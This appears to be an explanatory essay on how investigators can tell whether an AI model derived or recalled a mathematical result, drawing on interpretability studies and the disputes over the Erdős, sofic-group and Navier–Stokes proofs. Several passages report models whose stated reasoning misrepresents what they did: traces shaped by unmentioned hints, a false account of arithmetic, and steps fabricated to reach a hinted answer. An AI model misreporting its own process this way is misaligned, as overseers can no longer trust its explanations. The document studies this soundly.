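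Macar and colleagues also studied how an unmentioned hint affects a trace. They gave a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 exam questions along with an answer attributed to a professor, and found 40 questions where this made the model at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose that answer. For each question, they selected a trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, adding the first sentence of the trace, then the first two, and so on, and sampled 100 answers at each point.

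The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as the model received more of the trace. The hint had influenced many small choices, including which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often begins a correction, appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint. So a source can affect a trace without being named in it and without making any single sentence look suspicious.

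A remembered answer might steer a derivation in the same way. An investigator could test this by giving the trace, one sentence at a time, to a similar model whose training data ends before the answer was published. If the second model follows the argument but consistently makes a different choice at one step, that step deserves a closer look. The difference might come from the first model's memory, or the first model might just be better at mathematics.

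### Correct answers with no trace

A model can still answer correctly when its entire reasoning trace is removed. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested models on 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages (*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, January 2026). Without writing any reasoning, the largest model they tested, with 32 billion weights, solved about 20% of the problems on its first attempt in languages such as English, French and Chinese. The answers were numbers, not multiple-choice options, so lucky guesses are unlikely to explain so many successes.

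The models could have recalled these answers or calculated them internally without writing the steps. Either would make the trace unnecessary, but internal calculation is still a kind of derivation. Without a trace, the models did worse in Swahili than in English, but this doesn't show whether they recalled or calculated the answers. They might calculate less well from Swahili questions, or they might have seen the English versions more often in training.

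Liu and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations with the problems that a model had solved without a trace in at least one of ten attempts. They wrote two versions of each problem, one with a number changed so that the original answer would normally be wrong, and one reworded with the same meaning.

On the English problems with a changed number, the 32-billion-weight model gave the old answer at least once in ten attempts on 32% of problems without a trace and 20% with one. These figures overstate recall because about 10% of the edits had accidentally left the correct answer unchanged. On the reworded problems, the model found the correct answer at least once in ten attempts on 81% of problems without a trace and 99% with one.

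Liu and colleagues conclude that the models partly memorized the problems but mostly recomputed the answers, which goes further than their results justify. When the numbers in a problem were changed, they report how often a model gave the old answer, not how often it gave the new correct one. A model that forgot the old answer and guessed wrongly would look as though it had recomputed. The models could also have produced the rewording results by remembering a problem's content rather than its exact words. As with other altered-problem tests, the share of changed problems that a model solves correctly would be better evidence that it can calculate the answers.

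On much harder problems from the AIME competition, the models rarely reached the right answer without a trace or before the trace contained it. This makes hidden calculation a less likely explanation for a correct answer to a hard problem, at least for models of this size. If such a model answered a hard problem correctly with no trace, recall would be the first explanation to check.

The length of a trace is a poor guide to how much work the model did to reach its answer. One model that Liu and colleagues tested, Nemotron-32B, often wrote the correct answer within the first fifth of its reasoning steps and then continued to reflect on it. An investigator should find where the answer first appears and focus on the text before it.

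### Signals inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can check when it settles on an answer by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the final answer from the activity at each point in the trace. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did this with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On easy exam questions that relied on recall, the probe could identify the final answer long before the text revealed it. On difficult science questions that required several steps, the models' answers developed more gradually as they reasoned.

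Boppana and colleagues also found that backtracking and sudden realizations occurred almost exclusively in traces where the probe detected a large change in the model's expected answer. This supports treating false starts in a trace as evidence of real work. But it doesn't rule out recall, because the expected answer may have changed when the model recalled something.

A model may also write reasons for a choice it has already made. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict whether a model would use a tool before it wrote any reasoning. When they altered the internal signal for this decision, the model's behaviour changed in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. In the new trace, the model often justified the changed decision instead of resisting it. This shows that a plausible reason in a trace may not be the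 cause of the model's decision. Because the experiment concerned tool use, it doesn't show that models also choose mathematical answers before writing their reasoning.

Anthropic's 2025 study of addition found a similar mismatch between how Claude calculated and how it said it calculated. Claude added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit, but when asked how it got 95, it described adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people but had to develop its own way of doing it. Claude gave this explanation after answering, so it is closer to testimony than to a trace. Claude did calculate the answer, so showing that its explanation was false would not show that it recalled the answer.

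In another case from the same study, Anthropic gave Claude a hard calculation and a hint about the result. Claude sometimes worked backwards, writing intermediate steps chosen to lead to the suggested answer. A model that remembers a theorem's conclusion could construct a proof in the same way. If the proof were valid and new, the model would have recalled the result but derived the argument.

Tracing a computation like this gives much stronger evidence than reading an explanation, but it is hard to do for a long answer. Anthropic said in 2025 that its method captured only part of the computation, even for short prompts, and that a person needed several hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words.

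### Grokking and saved checkpoints

Developers usually save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training. These can show how a method developed. The clearest examples come from grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and much later learns a rule that works on new ones.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied grokking in a small network that learned to add numbers on a clock. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, 9 + 7 is 4; theirs had 113 hours. The network soon solved the sums in its training data but failed on others. After much more training on the same sums, it began to solve the others too. It had learned to represent each number as a rotation around a circle and to add by combining rotations.

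Nanda and colleagues took checkpoints from different stages of training, removed the rotation method's contribution, and measured how much worse the network did on sums it had already seen. This drop in performance grew well before the network could solve new sums, so the general method had been developing alongside the memorized answers even though the improvement on new sums looked sudden. Later, the network lost most of what it had memorized.

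Midway through this process, both memory and the general method could contribute to a correct answer, and the checkpoints made it possible to measure how much each contributed.

Nwadike and colleagues classify grokking as comprehension, which relies on learned associations. They reserve "reasoning" for a search in which the model chooses each step and decides when to stop. This matters for interpreting a trace because a network that has grokked addition can calculate a new sum, and so pass an altered-problem test, without writing any steps.

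Checkpoints could also help in a dispute about a large model. If a checkpoint saved before the model trained on a published proof can already prove the theorem, the model didn't need that proof. If the ability appears immediately after training on the proof and doesn't extend to altered versions of the theorem, recall is much more likely. The developer would need to have kept the checkpoints and a record of the training data's order. Even then, the checkpoints would show how the model acquired the ability but not which method it used for the disputed answer.

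### A "reasoning direction"

It would be much easier to classify an answer if a model had a single internal signal for reasoning. Some researchers have proposed one. At each layer, a model represents the text as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Researchers take the average point for reasoning questions and subtract the average point for factual ones:

direction = average for reasoning questions − average for factual questions

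They can then score a new question by how far its point lies along this direction.

In August 2026, Nabi tested this idea in *Beyond Fixed Directions* on Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 0.6 billion weights. The test used 200 mathematics problems as reasoning questions and 200 questions from trivia collections as factual ones, matched for length. A single direction classified 99.75% of the questions correctly.

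The direction changed when the model received further training in mathematical reasoning. Nabi calculated it separately for a version of the model with this training and compared the two directions by their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine averaged about 0.45 across the layers. The new direction still separated the questions almost perfectly. An investigator should therefore measure the direction separately in each version of a model.

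Vocabulary is a more serious problem. A classifier that saw only the words in the questions was right 96% of the time, so the direction may largely reflect differences between the wording of math and trivia questions. Nabi didn't test whether changing the model's activity along the direction would change how it answers, and calls the direction a way of separating tasks rather than a cause of reasoning.

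The measurement also comes from the end of the question, before the model has written an answer. A theorem whose proof the model has memorized would look like a mathematics problem, so it would probably score as reasoning even if the model then recited the proof. A fairer test would train a model on the solutions to a random half of a set of similar problems and check whether the direction can distinguish the answers the model recalls from the ones it works out.

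## A disputed case: AI proofs in mathematics

A computer can check a proof line by line if someone writes it in a formal language such as Lean. The check establishes that the theorem is true, but it does not show where the argument came from. In late 2025 and 2026, AI systems solved so many open problems that mathematicians had to keep asking where the proofs came from. At first the source was often an old paper that nobody had connected with the problem. By August 2026, some mathematicians suspected that the source was their own unpublished work.

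### Erdős problems that someone had already solved

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects Paul Erdős's problems. In early 2026 it listed 1,179 and marked 41% as solved. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) explains that "open" on this site means roughly that at least one mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of the open problems. All ten solutions were already in the literature. GPT-5 did useful work by finding them, but it retrieved the answers instead of deriving them.

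Feng and colleagues, a team led by Google DeepMind, then ran Aletheia, an AI agent built on Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems that the site still marked as open. The run lasted from 2 to 9 December 2025. Aletheia checks its own answers, and 212 passed that check as potentially correct. Mathematicians could clearly grade 200 of these, and they judged 137 to be fundamentally flawed and 63 to be technically correct. Of the 63, only 13 were meaningfully correct. The other 50 solved a problem that Erdős hadn't meant to ask, often because an ambiguous definition or a missing condition had made it too easy.

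The hardest step, after the grading, was finding out whether each solution was already in the literature. At one point Feng and colleagues counted nine solutions as new. The count fell to five as they and outside experts found earlier work, and to four a few days after they posted their paper. No solution was removed from the count because of a mathematical error.

The team's experts thought none of the new solutions was substantial enough for a research paper by itself. This helps explain why earlier solutions kept turning up. If a result is easy, the first person to prove it may mention it in passing in a paper about something else, where a search for the problem won't find it. The solution to problem 333 follows from a theorem that Erdős published with D. J. Newman in 1977, before he asked the question.

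### "Subconscious plagiarism"

For five of the 13 problems, Aletheia found an existing solution. For another four, it wrote a correct solution, and people found the earlier work afterwards. Feng and colleagues classify these four as independent rediscoveries. To check whether Aletheia had copied the earlier work, they searched the logs of its reasoning.

| Problem | Earlier source | What the logs showed |
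|---|---|---|
| 397 | A 2012 competition question | No sign of direct copying |
| 659 | A 2014 blog post with most of the argument | Aletheia had not opened the post |
| 935 | An online comment from 20 November 2025 | Aletheia had not opened the page |
| 1089 | A remark in a 1981 paper | Aletheia had not opened the paper, but often mentioned its sequel |

A search like this can rule out that the model looked up the answer during the run, but it can't show what the model had learned in training. Feng and colleagues therefore warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces training data without crediting the source.

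Problem 397 concerns the numbers C₁ = 2, C₂ = 6, C₃ = 20, C₄ = 70 and so on, where Cₘ is the number of ways to choose *m* things from 2*m*. Erdős asked whether there are only finitely many cases in which two products of these numbers are equal, if no number appears more than once. Aletheia found a formula that gives a new case for every whole number *k* from 3 upwards. One product uses the numbers in positions *k*, 2*k* − 2 and 8*k*² − 8*k* + 2, and the other uses positions *k* − 1, 2*k* and 8*k*² − 8*k* + 1. For *k* = 3, this gives:

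20 × 70 × C₅₀ = 6 × 924 × C₄₉

The two sides are equal because C₅₀ is exactly 3.96 times C₄₉, and 5,544 is 3.96 times 1,400. There are therefore infinitely many cases.

GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a mathematics system made by Harmonic, were later used together to find the same counterexample. The problem then turned out to be essentially identical to a question on the 2012 test that selected China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. One person on a web forum discussing the question calls it "too easy".

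The models may well have trained on this question and its solution, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that either derived the formula. But the formula depends on a standard trick, comparing each number with the one before it, and the examiners expected a strong student to find it unaided. An auditor could learn more by running an extraction test on a published solution and by asking the models a similar question about a different family of numbers.

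The record for problem 935 rules out more. Part of the problem involves "powerful" numbers, in which every prime factor appears at least twice, such as 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 and 9 = 3 × 3. Aletheia used the equation *x*² − 8*y*² = 1, whose solutions give infinitely many pairs of consecutive powerful numbers, such as 8 and 9, or 288 and 289. It then showed that the number after such a pair can be divisible by the square of an arbitrarily large prime.

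After Feng and colleagues posted their paper, Wouter van Doorn pointed out that he had used the same construction in a comment on a nearly identical problem. He had posted the comment less than two weeks before the run began and after the model's knowledge cutoff, so the model couldn't have trained on it. According to the logs, Aletheia hadn't opened the page either. This is good evidence that Aletheia didn't take the construction from van Doorn. But the construction's first step is standard, and Feng and colleagues compare the whole argument to an exercise for graduate students. The match is therefore easy to explain by common techniques, which the model could have learned from many other sources.

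Problem 1089 is the most suspicious of the four. The problem is to find how many points are needed, in a space with many dimensions, to guarantee a given number of different distances between them. Two mathematicians had answered it in a remark in 1981, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked. Aletheia never opened that paper, but its reasoning repeatedly mentioned a 1983 sequel with an almost identical title. Feng and colleagues call this a very likely case of subconscious plagiarism, even though it meets their definition of independent rediscovery. The trace shows that the model had learned about the surrounding literature, which makes it more likely that it had also learned about the remark, but the trace doesn't show that the model recalled the answer.

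A planned experiment can provide better evidence than a search of the logs. In August 2025, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a recent paper on gradient descent, a method that finds the lowest point of a curve by repeatedly stepping downhill. That version proved a result for steps of up to 1/*L*, where *L* measures how quickly the slope can change. GPT-5 Pro extended the result to 1.5/*L*. A second version of the paper had already extended it to 1.75/*L*, the best possible value.

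Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, report that the paper was too recent to be in the training data, that the reasoning trace contained no web search and that the model's proof was quite different from the one in the second version. A model that had copied the second version would probably have given 1.75/*L*, so the incomplete improvement to 1.5/*L* is also good evidence that GPT-5 Pro worked it out from the first version.

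### New results and familiar arguments

People who keep track of AI results now sort them by their relation to earlier work. One list, a community wiki started by Terence Tao, covers AI contributions to the Erdős problems up to 30 June 2026. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI in mathematics, counted its entries. For results with little human involvement, the wiki has three categories:

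| Comparable earlier work | Problems |
|---|---|
| Nobody has found any | 57 |
| Someone found it after the AI result | 24 |
| People knew of it beforehand | 37 |

In the first two categories combined, about 30% of the problems had comparable work that people found only after the AI had produced its result. That share could rise, because an entry moves from the first category to the second when somebody finds an old paper. The figure is rough because the categories can overlap and the list includes partial and incorrect results.

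An answer can also be implicit in the literature. It may follow from a more general theorem, for example, or appear elsewhere in different terminology. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) describes an AI search for open questions in Banach space theory, a branch of analysis. About 140 questions were classified as already answered in the literature and about 115 as having implied answers, though the paper warns that its searches were not exhaustive.

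A proof of a previously unsolved problem may still use a familiar argument. Kevin Barreto announced on 4 January 2026 that Aristotle had proved Erdős problem 728. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the forum user KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems credited to AI, searched the literature and found none. The problem was therefore recognized as the first from Bloom's site that an AI had solved autonomously with no known earlier solution. But in the DeepMind study, which he co-authored, Barreto stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human work. The argument appears to be inspired by the mathematician Carl Pomerance.

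The AI was apparently the first to solve problem 728, but Pomerance deserves some credit for the method. Anyone with access to a library can look for earlier work on many Erdős problems, but in the disputes that followed, the possible source was a company's private data, which outsiders can't search.

### The first non-sofic group

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The solutions came from Astra, a then-unreleased model, and all ten had Lean certificates, according to Shurui Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Within days, mathematicians were objecting to OpenAI's conduct, Howlett reported in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026). Liu notes that researchers in the field said key ideas might have come from their unpublished work.

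One of the ten results was the first known group that isn't "sofic". A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. A group is sofic if, for any finite part of it, rearrangements of a finite list can imitate how the operations combine, as closely as anyone likes. Mathematicians had wondered for about 27 years whether every group was sofic.

Andreas Thom, a group theorist at TU Dresden, and Gábor Kun had published an approach to the problem. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's result built heavily on their work, according to InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026), a summary of a report in The Verge. But Thom and a colleague had spent months discussing extensions of that work with ChatGPT. After the announcement, Thom emailed Bubeck and Mark Sellke at OpenAI to ask whether those conversations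 were in the training data and whether the model could read them while it worked on the proof.

Sellke replied, "Regarding your conversations with ChatGPT: that did not happen." Thom published the reply in September and argued that it answered only the question about direct access. He called it misleading and, in hindsight, "plainly dishonest". Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not publicly addressed his posts by 10 September, and that Thom didn't claim to have proof that OpenAI had used his chats. He asked the company to disclose the basis for its denial.

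Sellke's sentence could be a true answer to both questions. If someone at OpenAI had checked the training data and found none of Thom's conversations, "that did not happen" would be accurate. But Sellke doesn't say in it what anyone checked, so readers can rely on it only as far as they trust OpenAI.

Thom's main evidence was that Astra had used the same method as he and Kun had. This surprised him because, he said, most researchers had considered other approaches more promising, especially ones based on quantum games. He thought a model that hadn't seen his chats would probably have chosen a different method.

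Astra's use of an unpopular method is weaker evidence than it might seem. The method was already in print, so a model could have learned it without reading any private messages. People also see only the attempt that succeeded. A system that explores many approaches will report the one that works, even if most experts would have ranked it low, so Astra's choice might show only that the method was the right one.

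*Did OpenAI's Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician's Private ChatGPT Conversations?*, by The CyberSec Guru, quotes posts in which Thom refers to OpenAI's "detailed command of our techniques". Published papers could also explain that command. An unnecessary detail that appeared only in Thom's chats would be much better evidence.

Thom didn't switch off the setting that lets OpenAI train on his chats until 29 June. The setting applies to future conversations, so it doesn't settle what happened to the earlier ones. He also objected that de-identification wouldn't protect him because it "does not remove the intellectual content of a mathematical idea". This is a good point about credit. Removing names from medical records can protect patients, but a mathematician who wants credit for an idea is worse off if it remains without their name.

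### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million from the Clay Mathematics Institute, is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can if a smooth external force acts on the fluid. Two of the official problem's four versions allow such a force. Liu considers the forced question much easier and less interesting than the unforced one.

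The day before, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had published a related proof that a singularity can form under a smooth force in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). They had collaborated in a private capacity and had used several AI models, including OpenAI's.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives most of the dates in the dispute.

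| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge make their breakthrough |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears a rumour and starts work on the Millennium problems |
| 5 September | Its agents complete the Navier–Stokes proof |
| 6 September | OpenAI finishes checking the proof in Lean and contacts the pair |
| 7 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge publish their Euler result |
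| 8 September | OpenAI publishes its proof |

Buckmaster released a statement along with the pair's results. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a blog post that shares its title with OpenAI's announcement, quotes the main parts. Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI when it had sent its first prompt, and learned after some delay that it was in the past few days, "after information about our work had reached OpenAI". He also asked whether the model had trained on or had access to the pair's sessions in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, where they had been putting all their drafts throughout the project. He says OpenAI told him that the model hadn't looked up user data, but didn't answer when he asked again about training. Smithsonian Magazine reports that he added that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used the pair's data and that he was "not accusing anyone of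 anything".

OpenAI says it heard a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium problems. The rumour and its new model's performance encouraged it to set the model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. It gave the four versions of Navier–Stokes to separate groups of agents, so that some looked for a proof that fluids stay smooth and others for a singularity. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

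OpenAI also gave the system some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and found that a singularity can form in the Euler equations even without an external force. OpenAI then decided that Navier–Stokes was its most promising target. It moved agents over from other problems, gave them the Euler proof, and used Codex to collect each group's best ideas and pass them to other groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once, and the proof was ready about 88 hours after the first agents started.

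OpenAI says it acknowledged the pair's priority on the forced Euler problem and offered to release the results together. It also offered to show them every prompt it had used.

### Private sessions and published papers

The agents could have looked up the pair's private sessions while working on the problem. OpenAI denies this, saying that its researchers and agents "did not see any of their work through any means" before the pair published it, and that "no specific user data was accessed in order to solve this problem".

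Of OpenAI's statements about the proof's origin, this denial would be the easiest to check. An outside auditor could confirm it from the agents' tool-call logs and, if OpenAI keeps them, its records of who had opened the pair's stored sessions. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages in the Navier–Stokes effort, so the auditor would need software to search them.

The sessions could also have reached the model through training. OpenAI says it doesn't train on data from business customers by default, and people with personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Whether the pair's drafts could have been used therefore depends partly on their account type and settings. The dates allow for it, since the breakthrough came 13 days before OpenAI began training the new model, and the pair had been using Codex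 for months before that.

On 8 September, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" of its products had helped improve its models, though it said this was unlikely. Thom saw the statement as the caveat missing from Sellke's reply to him.

The sentence means less than it may seem to, because a developer that trains on any user data could say the same about almost every user and result. To rule out all influence, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without the pair's data and repeat the attempt, probably several times, since a single failure might be bad luck. Nobody is likely to do this for a model of that size.

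But OpenAI could find out with much less work whether the drafts were in the training data at all. Buckmaster and Alpöge could supply distinctive passages from their sessions, and OpenAI or an auditor could search for them. De-identification wouldn't prevent this, because it removes names but not equations. A search for exact wording could still miss a summary or a reworded version.

According to Smithsonian Magazine, OpenAI gave the *New York Times* a more strongly worded statement on the evening of 9 September, beginning "We can say categorically". The stronger wording is better evidence only if the company did something in the meantime to justify it, such as searching the training data. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026), published four days later, still found no evidence that the pair's private work had trained the model.

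Even in the worst case for OpenAI, the model could not have recalled a finished proof from the pair's published result, because the pair had solved the forced Euler problem, not the Navier–Stokes one. It would have needed to adapt their ideas to a fluid with viscosity, much as three systems in the First Proof test adapted Richard Schwartz's theorem about paper strips. The model would then have derived part of the proof, and the pair would deserve credit for the rest.

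Similarity between the proofs isn't clear evidence that the private sessions were the source either. At a press briefing, Bubeck said that OpenAI's model had solved its Euler problem by a totally different method from the pair's. Scientific American reports, however, that the full Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to theirs. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method.

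Published papers could also explain the similarity. According to Quanta Magazine, both teams relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed a strategy very different from the one most mathematicians were using. Two groups that start from the same papers are likely to use similar methods. The unusual strategy would have been strong evidence of copying from Buckmaster and Alpöge if they had been its only source.

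An investigator with the agents' messages could look for the first mention of this strategy. If an agent had just read a paper by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, the paper would be the obvious source. If the strategy first appeared in a prompt written by OpenAI's staff, the investigator would want to know where the staff got it. If an agent proposed it without having read anything relevant, the idea probably came from training, and the investigator couldn't tell from the messages whether it came from a paper or a private draft.

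### What a rumour can contribute

OpenAI has acknowledged one other influence, the rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. A rumour contains no proof, so a model can't retrieve an argument from it. But people who believe a solution is within reach may try a problem they would have considered hopeless, spend far more on it and continue after early failures.

A more specific rumour would help more. Suppose mathematicians had thought that a singularity and permanent smoothness were equally likely. A reliable rumour that the answer was a singularity would then provide only 1 bit of information, but a company could use it to stop trying to prove smoothness and put twice as many agents on proving a singularity. A rumour that mentioned an external force would narrow the search further. None of these rumours would supply the content of the 166-page proof.

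OpenAI says it gave its agents all four versions, so it didn't use the rumour to choose among them. It also says that its own Euler result, rather than the rumour, led it to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. But by 6 September the rumour had led OpenAI to believe that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved Navier–Stokes. The public account doesn't give the date when the rumour became that specific. If that was before OpenAI moved its agents to Navier–Stokes, the rumour may have influenced the decision, even if the Euler result was the main reason.

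OpenAI then learned from the pair that they had solved forced Euler. The rumour was therefore wrong when it prompted one of the largest AI efforts on a single mathematical problem. OpenAI's agents had no published proof to find, unlike the programming agent that guessed somebody had already fixed a fault and looked for the fix.

The rumour affects who deserves credit for the proof, but not whether the agents derived it. Even if OpenAI decided to try the problem because of somebody else's progress, the agents could have worked out every step themselves. Calling the proof "independent" would then be accurate about the argument but misleading about why OpenAI attempted it.

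### Records requested and released

Thom argued that users shouldn't have to reverse-engineer OpenAI's training to find out what happened, because only OpenAI has the data. According to The CyberSec Guru, the records he wanted included his account's privacy settings, the relevant datasets and model checkpoints, and the result of a check on his own conversations. He also wanted OpenAI to explain what it means by de-identified data.

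Jiang and colleagues propose a more general list of what anyone announcing an AI result in mathematics should disclose: the prompts, the tools, the problems that the system attempted and failed, what people contributed and how they searched for earlier work. They also want developers to preserve the full logs, including unsuccessful attempts, where this is legal and practical. Neither Thom's requests nor this list would be enough alone for the Navier–Stokes case, because full logs don't show what was in the training data, and inspecting that data wouldn't establish what OpenAI's staff had heard.

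| Possible source | Records that would test it |
|---|---|
| Lookup of private sessions | Tool-call logs and logs of access to stored user data |
| Training on private sessions | Account settings, training data and dated checkpoints |
| Published papers | Pages the agents opened, and the date of their copy of the internet |
| The rumour | Every prompt, and dated messages between staff |

The prompts that OpenAI offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge would have helped with the last row and might have revealed whether OpenAI's staff had suggested a method, but they wouldn't have answered Buckmaster's question about training.

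In September, OpenAI published the manuscript, a Lean version of the proof and its own description of the run. Jiang and colleagues observe that people can inspect the proof much more easily than the process that led to it, since the model remained internal. The Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem was "apparently" settled and that it would take its time evaluating the proof and assigning credit. Liu's notes from November mention the dispute over credit but no resolution.

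In October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results, and disclosed somewhat more about how it had produced them. It said it had posed about 4,000 problems, so readers know roughly how many attempts the successes came from. It also said that most results used a common procedure and took ChatGPT Pro an average of three hours of computing. For a few results, it included abridged summaries of the model's reasoning. Someone looking for signs of recall needs the full trace, because a summary may omit the remark that would reveal a source.

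None of these releases lets an outsider check whether a particular conversation was in the training data. Mathematicians can more easily protect future work, for example by using only services that keep no data, as the contributors to First Proof's second batch did.

Important proofs from sources other than OpenAI also have little public record of how they came about. On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, while working with Claude. Liu reports that the proof was released as a Lean formalization of about 17 million lines with a short explanatory note. On the same day, Buckmaster and Alpöge published a proof that a singularity can form in the Navier–Stokes equations without external force, again with a great deal of help from AI.

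## Weigh the evidence together, and keep records that can be weighed

In the Navier–Stokes dispute, no single record could have shown whether OpenAI's agents derived their proof. An investigator usually has to combine several incomplete pieces of evidence. Forensic scientists do this with likelihood ratios, which can measure support for derivation as well as for copying:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the model derived the answer) / P(evidence if the model retrieved it)

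A ratio above 1 favours derivation, and a ratio below 1 favours retrieval.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has proved a theorem, and an investigator at first considers it equally likely that the model derived the proof or recalled it. The investigator searches the training data and finds no copy of the proof. The model also proves altered versions of the theorem, and its reasoning trace contains real false starts, where it tried an idea, found that it failed and changed course. The figures below are invented.

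| Evidence | Chance if derived | Chance if retrieved | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search finds nothing | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| The model solves altered versions | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| The trace contains real false starts | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |

If the three items are unrelated, the investigator can multiply the even starting odds by all three ratios:

1 × 3 × 4 × 1.5 = 18

The odds are now 18 to 1 in favour of derivation, a probability of about 95%. The best single item would have raised it only to 80%.

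But the items may share a cause. If the model learned the proof from a reworded source, a search for the wording would miss that source, and the model might still adapt the idea to altered versions. Suppose that a quarter of retrieved answers come from reworded sources and the rest from exact copies:

| | Reworded source | Exact copy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved answers | 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
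| The search finds nothing | 900 | 300 | 1,200 (30%) |
| The model solves altered versions | 650 | 150 | 800 (20%) |
| Both | 585 | 15 | 600 (15%) |

The separate rates are the same as before, but here both results occur for 15% of retrieved answers, instead of the 6% expected if they were unrelated. Both occur for 72% of derived answers, so the combined ratio is 72/15, or 4.8, instead of 12. With the false starts included, the odds that the model derived the answer are 7.2 to 1, a probability of about 88%.

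The probability of derivation also falls if the search missed a data source. Suppose it left out users' chats, where the proof was most likely to have come from. Finding nothing would then be about equally likely whether the model derived the proof or recalled it, so the ratio for that finding would drop from 3 to about 1. In the simple calculation, the odds of derivation would fall to 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. If someone then searched the chats and found the proof, the ratio would be 10% divided by 70%, or one seventh, and the probability would fall to about 46%.

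### How experts estimate and misuse these ratios

The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, warns against the prosecutor's fallacy. Here, the fallacy would be to say that derivation is 18 times as likely as retrieval because the evidence is 18 times as probable if the model derived the answer. The two figures match in the example only because the starting odds were even. If the proof looked so familiar that the starting odds of derivation were 1 to 10, the same evidence would raise them to 1.8 to 1, a probability of 64%.

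The guidance also limits how precisely experts should report a ratio. They can give two significant figures for a ratio of 10 or more if they have enough good, relevant data. With limited data, they should report only the order of magnitude and describe it in words. If they have only their own experience, they should use words alone and say what the opinion is based on. When experts combine these methods, they should report the result as they would for the least precise one.

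DNA analysts have reference databases, and the regulator publishes separate guidance on using them, *The use of allele frequency databases to assign a likelihood ratio* (2026). Nobody has a comparable database of derived and retrieved proofs, so reporting a likelihood ratio of 18 would suggest more precision than the evidence supports.

On the regulator's scale, a ratio between about 10 and 100 means that the observations are "more probable" under one explanation, and a ratio between about 3 and 10 means "slightly more probable". A ratio below about 3 doesn't help to decide between the explanations, so the false starts in the example wouldn't help by themselves. Allowing for the shared cause reduces the combined ratio from 18 to 7.2, which changes the conclusion from "more probable" to "slightly more probable".

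Even a carefully calculated ratio depends on personal judgement, as Lund and Iyer explain in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017). An expert has to decide how likely each version of events is before calculating the ratio. In the example, the share of retrieved answers that come from reworded sources, a quarter, was a guess. If it were half, the combined ratio would be about 3.7 instead of 7.2. Two investigators could therefore agree on how well every test works and still report very different ratios. Lund and Iyer recommend reporting the range of ratios that reasonable assumptions can produce.

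They also argue that decision theory gives a juror no reason to adopt an expert's ratio. *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"* (2018) accuses them of misunderstanding the method, but says everyone agrees that a juror shouldn't accept the expert's figure without further thought. *What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?* rejects personal probabilities altogether and argues that experts should estimate the ratio from measurements and report how precise the estimate is.

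Measured error rates would be the best replacement for the invented figures in the example. To measure them, researchers could train some models with a set of solutions and others without it, then have investigators judge which models had seen the solutions. The Forensic Science Regulator recommends similar tests for forensic experts, in which only the organizers know the right answer.

### The three kinds of evidence compared

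| | Process records | Data provenance | Memorization audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can prove | The model looked up the answer during the run | The answer was in the training data, or first appeared after training ended | The model has stored particular content |
| What it can't prove | The model didn't recall the answer | The model used an answer that was available | The model recalled the answer on this occasion |
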